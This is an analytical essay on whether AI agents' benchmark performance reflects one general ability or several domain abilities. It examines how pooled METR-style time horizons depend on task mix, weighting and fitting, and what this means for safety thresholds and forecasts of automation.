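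The human scores alone can hardly account for the whole gain, because there are only about 50 of them. To produce a gain of 1,000, each would have to be roughly 200 million times as probable, on average, with four abilities as with one. But including people could also affect the comparison indirectly. If an ability scale has to fit both people and AI models, its estimates of how hard the puzzles are for AI may be wrong, which would make its predictions of the AI models' scores worse too. Refitting both versions without people, and then without the puzzles, would show how many abilities are needed to explain the AI models' scores alone. The published comparisons don't include this test.

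Predicting one left-out score at a time is also an easy test, because a near copy of the missing score often remains in the data. Many AI models appear several times with different reasoning settings, and several benchmarks are overlapping parts of GPQA. A peculiarity of GPQA questions could therefore be mistaken for a broad ability. A harder test would hide the scores of all versions of a model on half of the agentic benchmarks and predict them from the other half.

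The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available, so the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of abilities. The developers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a series tends to be better than the last. All ten runs then found the same four abilities. These assumptions improved the predictions by only about 107, so they explain little of the gain from using four abilities instead of one. However, they largely determine which four abilities appear.

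Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, where there are few human scores. In those runs, 18 older or smaller AI models also moved on the agentic scale, but the leading models did not. The ability for older question answering is also doubtful, because the eight benchmarks that define it best have no results for models released after mid-2024. It may partly reflect when developers used those benchmarks.

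The agentic ability in this model differs from Epoch's second component. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so Epoch's component describes only the variation that general capability does not explain. The four abilities, by contrast, can all rise together as AI models improve, so a newer model may have much higher agentic ability than an older one because it is better at everything.

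### Why the number of abilities varies between studies

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 language tasks. These included everyday language understanding, reading long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues used the same kind of factor analysis on their ten benchmarks but found only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

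To decide how many factors to keep, Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, while Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, along with a target of 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule can keep too many factors when there are few models. If one ability explained half the variance in each of the 44 tasks and the rest were noise, then with 60 models, chance would push about seven more eigenvalues above 1, and the rule would keep about eight factors instead of one.

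The eight factors are probably not all noise, because many group similar tasks together. They also changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models. But some are weak. The factor for social and ethical judgement explains only about 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it (a loading of 0.38). When Maimon and colleagues kept six or seven factors instead, some of the eight merged or disappeared, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

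The factors that appear also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because a factor can appear only if several benchmarks share it. A single vision test among twelve benchmarks will just look unusual, even though a set with ten vision tests could produce a vision factor. All 44 tasks in Maimon and colleagues' study require a classification or a piece of text, so their analysis could not have found an agentic factor.

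A narrow choice of benchmarks can also make a general ability look specialised. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains, and 76.8% after an adjustment for fluid reasoning. This suggests that the factor isn't just fluid reasoning, but it could still reflect something else that helps models with most tasks, such as broader knowledge. To tell whether creativity is a separate ability, an analyst would need to analyse creative and ordinary benchmarks together.

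The number of factors can also change when researchers add new models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac then reported one general factor. Zhou and colleagues cite such changes as a reason not to measure a model's abilities relative to other models.

They instead define 18 scales in advance, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other minds. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or above on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. These abilities are much like time horizons, but each kind of demand has its own scale.

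One of the 18 scales, called Volume, is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. Zhou and colleagues separate it from cognitive demands because ten easy additions take longer than one but require no better grasp of arithmetic. METR's basic fit, by contrast, uses human time as its only measure of difficulty.

The 18 scales are not evidence of 18 abilities, because questions can differ in how much logic and knowledge they require even if the same models are always better at both. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 15 language models is more relevant. They found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning. A small reasoning model could therefore score higher than a larger model without this training on logic but lower on knowledge, and explaining that would require at least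 two abilities. However, these questions are all text-based and do not test agentic work.

### Evidence from agentic tasks alone

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted an IRT model to results on individual tasks from four agentic coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests whether agents can speed up software. They split each agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold:

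p = σ(θ_m + θ_s − b)

Here θ_m is the language model's ability, θ_s is the scaffold's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. θ_m and θ_s are the same for every task, so each agent still has one ability.

Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by pairing successful results with failed ones and calculating how often the model gave the success a higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. On results left out of the fitting, the success had the higher predicted probability in 93.0% of pairs across the four benchmarks combined.

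The study did not test whether agents need more than one ability, but its results allow a rough comparison. A model fitted to all four benchmarks together, with difficulties estimated from the full results, ranked 91.3% of pairs correctly on SWE-bench Pro and 91.2% on GSO. Fitting each benchmark separately, which lets an agent's ability differ between them, gave about 92% on both, an improvement of less than one percentage point. The two fits may include slightly different agents, and both were fitted to the same results they predict.

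A moderate strength in one kind of coding would barely change this measure, because most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting each task's average success rate, without knowing anything about the agent, ranked 85.2% of pairs correctly. Adding the abilities of the language model and scaffold raised this to 93.0% for agents left out of the fitting. If all differences in overall ability add only about eight points, smaller differences between kinds of coding would add much less.

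The choice of scaffold could also create separate strengths, for instance if one language model worked unusually well with a particular set of tools. Ge and colleagues tried letting some language models benefit more than others from a good scaffold, but this did not noticeably improve predictions on SWE-bench Verified. They warn that the effects of the language model and the scaffold may stop being independent as developers train more models to work with specialised scaffolds.

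*FrontierCS 2* (2026) similarly gives each of 12 agents a single strength on computer science research and development tasks. Ranking the agents by strength gives nearly the same order as ranking them by pass rate. This is weak evidence for one ability, because two overall averages can agree however many abilities there are.

*PACE* (2026) argues that agentic scores should be predictable from simpler tests. SWE-bench, for example, requires planning, writing code and checking the result, and non-agentic benchmarks already measure all of these. Zhu's predictions of work benchmarks partly support this argument, although some of the predictors were agentic. If the argument is right, agentic coding would mostly combine abilities that models also use elsewhere, and a separate agentic ability would add little.

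The results give little reason to treat agentic coding as separate from general capability. Computer use is a stronger candidate for a separate ability, since it has two of the three largest weights in Epoch's second component. But that component is borderline and based on older models, and METR's computer-use horizons could be short because the tasks are harder for all agents by the same amount.

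### One underlying ability, or improving everything at once?

Epoch offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities.

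Existing benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but scores on a new kind of task that no developer has trained for would differ. In the deep world, models with higher general capability should do better on it straight away. In the contingent world, general capability should predict little about the results, and scores should rise only once developers start training for the task. Time horizons in that world would keep growing only in domains where developers keep investing.

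Epoch sees Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, but that training could improve performance on other tasks too, as it would in the deep world.

Some results suggest the opposite. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step were also better at understanding other minds and social situations, which suggests that training can improve dissimilar skills. But developers may have included questions about minds and social situations in the training too. The neuropsychological tests of Haznitrama and colleagues are closer to a new kind of task. Scores on them correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, which fits the deep world,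 but the sample was only ten models.

Epoch proposes a similar test on a larger scale: find an unusual benchmark that is absent from models' training data and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. Outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are new to a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make models seem less general than they are. This test would also work best with models released at about the same time, because newer models are more likely to have trained on something similar to the benchmark.

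Developers could run a more direct experiment by training one copy of a model only on hacking tasks and another only on machine learning research, then measuring both copies' horizons in both domains. If training on hacking tasks lengthened the cybersecurity horizon by two doublings and the research horizon by nearly as much, that would favour the deep explanation. If the research horizon hardly changed, the two domains would probably depend on separate abilities that developers have so far improved together.

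## What do several abilities do to a single horizon number?

If agents have several abilities, a pooled horizon is roughly an average of an agent's domain horizons, with weights that depend on each domain's share of the tasks. An agent with uneven abilities can rise or fall in the ranking when only the mix of tasks changes. The mix also affects how fast the pooled horizon grows and how far the 80% horizon is below the 50% horizon.

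### Two agents with the same pooled horizon

Suppose agent A has a software horizon of 8 hours and a cybersecurity horizon of 30 minutes, while agent B has a horizon of 2 hours in both domains. Every success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time. If each domain supplies half of the tasks at every length, A's overall success rate on tasks of t hours is the average of two curves:

p(t) = ½ σ(0.6(log₂ 8 − log₂ t)) + ½ σ(0.6(log₂ 0.5 − log₂ t))

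This gives the following success rates:

| Human time | A, software | A, cybersecurity | A, average | B, either domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 65% | 80% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 5% | 20% | 14% |

Both agents have a pooled 50% horizon of 2 hours. B has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task in either domain, but that forecast would be wrong for A in both domains.

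The 80% horizon is about 15 minutes for A and 24 minutes for B. A's averaged curve is flatter, with a slope of 0.43 instead of 0.6 at 2 hours, because A starts to fail cybersecurity tasks early but still completes many long software tasks. A's 50% horizon is eight times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with five times for B and four to six times in METR's original results.

A flat curve can have causes other than uneven abilities. Errors in the human times also flatten it, and METR tentatively estimates that correcting for them would raise 80% horizons by about 20%. A single ability could also produce A's curve if cybersecurity tasks were as hard for every agent as software tasks 16 times as long.

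### The mix of tasks can change the ranking

B's horizons are the same whatever the mix, but A's depend heavily on the share of software tasks:

| Share of software tasks | A's 50% horizon | A's 80% horizon | B's 50% and 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.1 hours | 42 minutes | 2 hours, 24 minutes |
| 60% | 2.8 hours | 20 minutes | 2 hours, 24 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 2 hours, 24 minutes |
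| 20% | 47 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 hours, 24 minutes |

A is well ahead of B when most tasks are software and well behind when most are cybersecurity. When 60% of the tasks are software, A leads at 50% reliability and B leads at 80%.

The ranking changes only because the agents have different strengths. If every agent's cybersecurity horizon were 16 times shorter than its software horizon, changing the mix of tasks would lengthen or shorten all pooled horizons by the same factor.

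The mix of tasks affects the pooled horizon more when an agent's domain horizons are further apart. Raising the software share from 50% to 55% lengthens A's pooled horizon by 19%. If A's domain horizons differed by a factor of 64 instead of 16, the same change would lengthen it by 40%. Gaps of that size exist between software and computer-use horizons.

How an analyst weights tasks also changes the mix. Suppose a suite has nine software tasks from nine different families and nine cybersecurity tasks from a single family, with the same spread of lengths in both domains. If every task counts equally, software has half the weight and A's horizon is 2 hours. If every family counts equally, software has 90% of the weight and A's horizon is 6.5 hours. With METR's square-root weights, software has 75% of the weight and A's horizon is 4.5 hours.

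Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon relative to a distribution of tasks and point out that these weightings correspond to different distributions. The choice makes little difference in METR's actual suite, since METR found that dropping its weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

### What a logistic fit estimates

The horizons in these examples are the points where A's averaged curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR instead fits a logistic curve to the results. The average of two logistic curves is not logistic, so the fitted horizon also depends on the distribution of task lengths.

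The simplest case is a suite whose lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, from tasks the agent almost always completes to tasks it almost never completes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent's overall success rate would then be enough to find its 50% horizon. A logistic fit makes the predicted number of successes equal to the actual number, and with evenly spread lengths, this number determines the midpoint of the curve. If domain d has a share w_d of the tasks and the agent's horizon there is h_d, the pooled horizon H is given by

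log H = Σ w_d log h_d

The fitted horizon is a weighted geometric mean of the domain horizons. With 80% software tasks, A's fitted horizon would be 4.6 hours, slightly less than the 5.1 hours at which its averaged curve crosses 50%. With 20% software tasks, its fitted horizon would be 52 minutes, slightly more than the 47 minutes at which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

If the task lengths are bunched together, the fitted horizon can be further off. If an equal-mix suite has only 1-minute and 15-minute tasks, A's average success rates are 97% and 80%. Extending the logistic curve through these two points to longer tasks gives a horizon of 83 minutes. With only 16-hour and 240-hour tasks, the same method gives 2.9 hours. For B, any two lengths give exactly 2 hours because its true curve is logistic.

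A strong agent's failures on short tasks can even lengthen its fitted 50% horizon. METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The original failures had made the curve shallower, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain its far end. METR does not link these failures to any domain, but a weakness in a domain with mostly short tasks could have the same effect.

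In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that doing better on long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so extra successes on long tasks can flatten all of it. An agent that improved only in a domain with long tasks could therefore appear to become less reliable on short ones.

### The pooled horizon as a composite

Psychometricians have studied the same problem in school tests. In *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024) describe Wang's 1986 conjecture that a one-ability model fitted to a test of several abilities estimates a weighted sum of them. For a mathematics test with algebra and geometry questions, the sum gives more weight to whichever ability has more questions, or questions that separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply.

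Averaging also occurs when strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Ackerman (1987), in *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation*, describes a simulation in which Ansley and Forsyth fitted a one-ability model to data from tasks that required two abilities. The model's estimates were closely related to the average of the two abilities.

A composite horizon can still be informative. A company whose work is 80% software and 20% cybersecurity could reasonably prefer A to B based on a suite with that mix, as long as the task lengths also match its work. The same number would be a poor guide for a company that does only cybersecurity.

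### Effects on the trend

Suppose software horizons double every 4 months and cybersecurity horizons every 8 months. With the geometric mean, the pooled doubling time T follows from the domain doubling times T_d:

1/T = Σ w_d / T_d

An equal mix gives 1/T = ½(1/4 + 1/8) = 3/16, so the pooled horizon doubles about every 5.3 months. It doubles every 4.4 months if 80% of the tasks are software tasks, and every 6.7 months if 20% are. A single ability would produce the same trends under step 2 of the ladder of models.

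The 80% horizon can grow at a different rate from the 50% horizon. A domain's influence at any point on the averaged curve is proportional to w_d p_d(1 − p_d), where p_d is the domain's success rate at that point. At A's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the success rates are 95% in software and 65% in cybersecurity. Software has only 16% of the influence there because A already completes nearly all software tasks of that length.

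After 8 months of growth, A's successor would have horizons of 32 hours in software and 1 hour in cybersecurity. On an equal mix of the two, the pooled 50% horizon would have grown from 2 to 5.7 hours, but the pooled 80% horizon would have grown only from 15 to 33 minutes, doubling every 7 months. The pooled 50% horizon would overstate progress for anyone who needs reliable results in both domains.

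Changing the suite can also change the trend. When METR released its larger suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. Two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while recent models had longer ones. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A different mix of domains could have a similar effect, although METR does not give this as the cause.

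### When long tasks come from one domain

So far, each domain has had the same mix of short and long tasks. If long tasks come mostly from one domain, a strong agent's horizon mainly reflects its ability in that domain. METR's original suite had a similar problem, because half of its tasks of eight hours or more were machine learning research.

Suppose agents start with horizons of 15 minutes in both domains, and horizons again double every 4 months in software and every 8 months in cybersecurity. One suite uses software for all tasks under an hour and cybersecurity for all longer ones. Another suite does the reverse. The pooled horizon is where the success rate falls below 50%:

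| Month | Software horizon | Cybersecurity horizon | Pooled, long tasks in cybersecurity | Pooled, long tasks in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 16 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 16 hours |

In the first suite, the pooled horizon follows software for 8 months, stays flat for the next 8, and then follows cybersecurity. Both domains improve steadily throughout, but the flat stretch might lead a reader to conclude that progress had stalled. In the second suite, the pooled horizon grows eightfold between months 8 and 16, doubling every 2.7 months, which is faster than in either domain.

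In month 12, the second suite has no single 50% horizon, because an agent would fail most 50-minute tasks, which are all in cybersecurity, but complete most 90-minute tasks, which are all in software. For the horizon to be well defined, Nguyen and Fithian have to assume that success falls steadily as tasks take humans longer. A logistic fit would always return a number and smooth out the jumps, but that number would measure mostly cybersecurity in weak agents and software in strong ones.

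School tests show the same shift. Ackerman recounts a 1986 simulation by Reckase and colleagues in which easy questions tested one ability and hard questions tested another. People near the bottom of the resulting scale differed mostly in the first ability, while people near the top differed mostly in the second.

Ackerman then tried a milder version, in which 40 questions shifted gradually from one ability to the other as they got harder. When the abilities were uncorrelated, one of two common fitting programs still showed the shift clearly and the other barely did. When the abilities had a correlation of 0.9, the shift nearly disappeared in both.

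Liao and colleagues measured how much the weights change. They simulated 10,000 people taking 20 questions on each of two abilities, with a correlation of 0.7 between the abilities, and varied the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. When the difference was largest, the ability tested by the easier questions had a weight of 0.62 in the lower half of the scale, and the other ability had a weight of 0.36. In the upper half, the weights were 0.35 and 0.62. When the two sets were equally difficult, the weights were about equal throughout.

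Such a change matters less if the abilities are closely related. If they had a correlation of 0.7, the weighted sums from the lower and upper halves would have a correlation of about 0.97 and would rank most people similarly. For agents, the effect should therefore be small among models from many different years, because their domain horizons rise together. It could be much larger among models released in the same month.

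Liao and colleagues found the shift in real data too, using a reading test that more than 75,000 young American pupils took. Pupils named letters in the easiest questions and filled in missing words in the hardest. The ability behind the easiest questions had a weight of 0.44 in the lower half of the scale but only 0.16 in the upper half.

Researchers disagree about whether a scale is valid if its subject changes. As Liao and colleagues describe the debate, Carlson argues that such a scale can still measure growth sensibly, while Strachan and colleagues consider the resulting scores distorted. Carlson's argument suits a school subject in which teachers cover different material each year. If developers also move their agents from short coding tasks to long research projects, a horizon that changes subject could still measure the agents' progress.

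Comparing growth rates is harder to defend. Martineau (2006), in *Distorting Value Added*, examines estimates of how much teachers and schools add to pupils' progress when test content changes from grade to grade. The change can distort the estimates, because pupils may seem to learn faster or slower when the test starts measuring something else. The same objection applies to a claim that AI progress has sped up if the earlier and later parts of the trend depend on different domains.

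### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which randomly redraws task families, tasks and runs. The intervals show how much a horizon depends on which families happen to be in the suite. They also reflect some variation in the mix of domains, because a redraw may contain more or fewer software families than the original suite.

The bootstrap covers only a narrow range of mixes, however. Suppose 79 equally weighted families are split about evenly between software and cybersecurity. The software share in a random draw has a standard deviation of √(0.25/79), or 5.6 percentage points, so it falls between 39% and 61% in about 95% of draws. Over that range, A's pooled horizon runs from 1.4 to 2.9 hours, before adding any other source of error. If the designers had chosen 80% software tasks, A's horizon would have been 5.1 hours, but a bootstrap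 from the even split would almost never produce such a mix.

Uneven abilities also affect comparisons between agents. METR notes that these are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If a random draw contains unusually easy tasks, most horizons rise together, and the error partly cancels out when two agents are compared. But a draw with extra software families lengthens A's horizon and leaves B's unchanged, so the mix of task families can change which agent ranks higher. METR bootstraps each agent independently, so its published intervals do not show which errors two agents share.

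METR says its interval for the doubling time shows how likely an entirely new set of tasks would be to give the same estimate. If the tasks draw on several abilities, this is true only if the new tasks come from the same mix of domains and their length varies with domain in the same way. If the suite contains no tasks from some domain, random draws from it won't either, so the interval cannot reflect how well agents would do in that domain.

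## Should agents get one horizon or several?

How many horizons an agent needs depends on their use. One pooled horizon is enough to follow overall progress on a fixed set of tasks. A safety threshold for hacking needs a cybersecurity horizon, and a forecast of when AI will automate a whole job needs a horizon for each kind of work in the job. METR's current suite is too small to measure separate horizons for four domains precisely.

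### Four ways to report the results

| Report | What it needs | What it hides | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled horizon with a stated task mix | One large suite with fixed shares of each domain at every length | Strengths and weaknesses in particular domains | People following long-run progress |
| Separate horizon for each domain | Many tasks of the right lengths in every domain | Unevenness within a domain | Risk assessors and specialised buyers |
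| General ability with adjusted domain horizons | Some tasks in every domain and results from many agents | Part of an unusual agent's strength | People comparing agents on limited data |
| Ability score with no conversion to time | Many overlapping benchmarks, but no human times | What work an agent can do | People ranking models across many benchmarks |

A pooled horizon is hard to interpret unless the mix of tasks is public and stays the same. For example, in OpenAI's records of its own staff's work, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that its agents complete alone rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46%, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if staff now delegate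 harder work, and less if staff have learned to delegate only what agents do well.

A fixed suite of tasks avoids this problem, but METR has changed its suite. METR (2026) acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing the tasks it added in January 2026.

An ability score makes it easier to combine different kinds of test. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can include many benchmarks in its index because the index isn't tied to human time, but that this also makes the index harder to interpret. An ability score suits work where human time barely predicts success, such as answering questions about videos. An analyst could also give each agent a separate score for each domain.

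### Safety thresholds

A developer might plan to add safeguards once an agent's cybersecurity horizon reaches 4 hours. One agent has horizons of 8 hours in cybersecurity and 30 minutes in software, and a second has the reverse. On an equal mix of tasks, both have a pooled horizon of 2 hours. If the developer applied the 4-hour threshold to the pooled horizon, it would miss the first agent. Lowering the threshold to 2 hours would catch both, although the second agent's cybersecurity horizon is only 30 minutes.

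If agents differed in only one ability, the developer could still use a pooled horizon by working out which value corresponds to a 4-hour horizon in cybersecurity. If they differ in several, no pooled value separates the dangerous agents from the others.

OpenAI already sets separate risk thresholds for each domain. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A single ability could explain this result, because Astra may be the stronger model overall and Sol may be strong enough to meet only the cybersecurity threshold. Even so, OpenAI needs to know how capable each model is in each domain.

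### Whole jobs depend on the weakest domain

An agent can take over a whole job only when it is good enough at every part. Suppose it needs a horizon of R_d in each domain d, its current horizon there is h_d, and that horizon doubles every T_d months. The time until it can do the whole job is

max over d of T_d log₂(R_d / h_d)

The last domain to reach the required horizon therefore determines when an agent can do the job. Suppose a job requires a 40-hour horizon in both software and computer use, and the agent's current horizons are 16 hours in software and 15 minutes in computer use. If both double every 4 months, software will reach 40 hours in about 5 months and computer use in about 29. With an equal mix of the two kinds of task, the pooled horizon is 2 hours now and will reach 40 hours in about 17 months, when the computer-use horizon will still be only 5 hours. A forecast based on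 the pooled horizon would be about a year too early.

The job's requirements matter as much as the agent's horizons. If the job involved only computer-use tasks of up to an hour, the agent would be ready for those in 8 months. (A 50% horizon is also a low standard for most jobs, so a real forecast would use a higher success rate.)

Uneven performance can also hold up automation within a single occupation. iXBT reports that in OpenAI's research work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or test models and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The four rates average 51%. But if a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would complete the project only 4% of the time. Even if the outcomes were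 correlated, the rate could not exceed 25%, the success rate for the hardest kind of task.

Improving the weakest part also helps the most. Raising its success rate from 25% to 50% would double the chance of completing the project, whereas perfect monitoring would raise that chance by only about a quarter. People can do the parts that agents fail at, so agents may speed up the work long before they automate the whole job. If agents instantly did half the work and people did the other half, the project would take half as long.

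Judgement may be agents' weakest skill in AI research. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. According to iXBT, most of OpenAI's researchers credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A long horizon on tasks that a program can score is weak evidence of when agents will match people's judgement.

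### Why short tasks remain unautomated

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asks why people still did so many ten-minute tasks themselves when the best models of early 2025 had horizons of about an hour. Part of its answer is that horizons differ between domains. On OSWorld, people completed about 73% of the computer-use tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI system completed just over 40%. An analysis based on chess would instead have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

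Domain differences are only part of Epoch's explanation. Many tasks need far more than 50% reliability, and extending METR's curve to 99% would have cut a one-hour horizon to under a minute. Real tasks also depend on context. A model may write good emails but be unable to answer one about a job offer, because it does not know whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free. Separate domain horizons would not reveal this problem if the test tasks supplied all the necessary information.

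Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from OpenAI and Google. He argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. The gap matters for forecasting automation, but it is between tidy and messy work in the same field, so it is not evidence that agents have separate abilities in different fields.

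A pooled horizon can still be useful for measuring change. If the mix of tasks stays fixed, a longer horizon means agents have become better at that mix. Epoch itself puts more emphasis on how fast METR's horizon doubles than on how long it is.

### Do hours mean the same thing in every domain?

METR makes only limited claims for its horizons. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Kwa writes that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. He stands by the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks, but sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR writes on its tracker that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can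 automate all jobs, because most jobs involve more context and more contact with other people than its tasks do, and the work is less clearly defined.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), a critical essay on LessWrong, questions whether difficulties in different fields have a common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. The essay argues that tasks can be difficult scientifically, computationally or socially, and that time doesn't put these difficulties on one scale.

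Giving each domain its own horizon reduces this problem but does not remove it. According to the essay, software engineering alone ranges from making a web page to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A domain's horizon is therefore still an average over quite different tasks.

One commenter replies that METR's trend is an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory of difficulty. The essayist accepts that even a crude measure might have predictive value, but doubts that this one does for transformative AI. Researchers can check in each domain whether human time predicts agents' success. It predicts success well on METR's tasks and poorly on short office tasks, so a horizon is a reasonable summary for METR's tasks but a poor one for the office tasks.

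Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of general AI capability has meaningful intervals like those of a thermometer, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719 minutes on the figures he uses, would be larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. He considers this implausible.

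Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes this oddity, but there is no independent evidence that each doubling is an equal gain in capability. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. Steady progress in AI would then look exponential when measured in hours. Epoch's index has a similar weakness, because the size of its steps depends on the curve Epoch assumes to relate ability to benchmark scores.

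Lewis accepts that measurements can put models in roughly the right order. The related essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* likewise treats a higher mathematics score as a sign that a model is better at mathematics, but not of how much better. Such measurements are enough to rank agents on a fixed mix of tasks, or to tell whether one has passed a threshold. Lewis's argument applies to treating a doubled horizon as doubled capability, or a faster trend in horizons as proof that capability is growing faster.

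Splitting the horizon by domain does not answer Lewis's objection, because each domain horizon has the same problem with intervals. He advises asking narrower questions. To judge cybersecurity risk, for example, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums and reported software vulnerabilities as well as test results. A cybersecurity horizon would fit more naturally into that assessment than a pooled one.

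### The cost of separate horizons

Dividing METR's 228 tasks equally among software, research, cybersecurity and reasoning would leave 57 per domain, or about 40 without the SWAA steps, which take people only seconds. About eight tasks in each domain would be rated at eight hours or more, and most of those human times are estimates.

With a quarter of the tasks, METR's usual error bars would widen from about a factor of two in each direction to a factor of four, so if the measured horizon were 4 hours, the true one could be anywhere from 1 to 16 hours. Strong agents' estimates would probably lose even more precision. When METR roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's error bar fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Eight such tasks per domain would be fewer than the 14 in the original suite.

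Keeping today's precision in all four domains would take roughly 912 tasks, including 124 that take at least eight hours each. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. At eight hours per attempt, timing the long tasks alone would take about 4,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study. Measuring 99% horizons would take far more work. METR estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

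Adding tasks only in the domain that matters for a decision would take less work. Lyptus Research's cybersecurity study used 291 tasks, more than METR's whole suite. The strongest agents may still be too capable to measure, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated. But a lower limit on an agent's time horizon can be enough for a safety decision. If an agent completes nearly every eight-hour hacking task, it has passed a four-hour threshold, even if the margin is unknown.

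### Borrowing strength from other results

Statisticians often deal with small samples by pulling noisy estimates towards an average, which they call shrinkage. Nguyen and Fithian already do this for difficulty. Their model assumes that the shifts for METR's task families come from a common distribution, so a family with little data gets a shift closer to zero. An analyst could treat each agent's domain deviations in the same way:

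adjusted deviation = observed deviation × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical size of true deviations across agents, and s is the standard error of the measurement, both in doublings of human time. The noisier the measurement, the more the adjusted horizon depends on the agent's general ability.

Suppose an agent's general ability predicts a cybersecurity horizon of 2 hours, but its cybersecurity results alone give 8 hours, two doublings higher. If τ is 0.75 and s is 1, the analyst keeps 36% of the deviation, or 0.72 doublings, and the adjusted horizon is about 3.3 hours. The 95% interval is about 1.5 to 7.4 hours, compared with 2.1 to 31 hours from the cybersecurity results alone. This calculation assumes that the deviations are normally distributed and that the analyst knows τ and the agent's general ability accurately.

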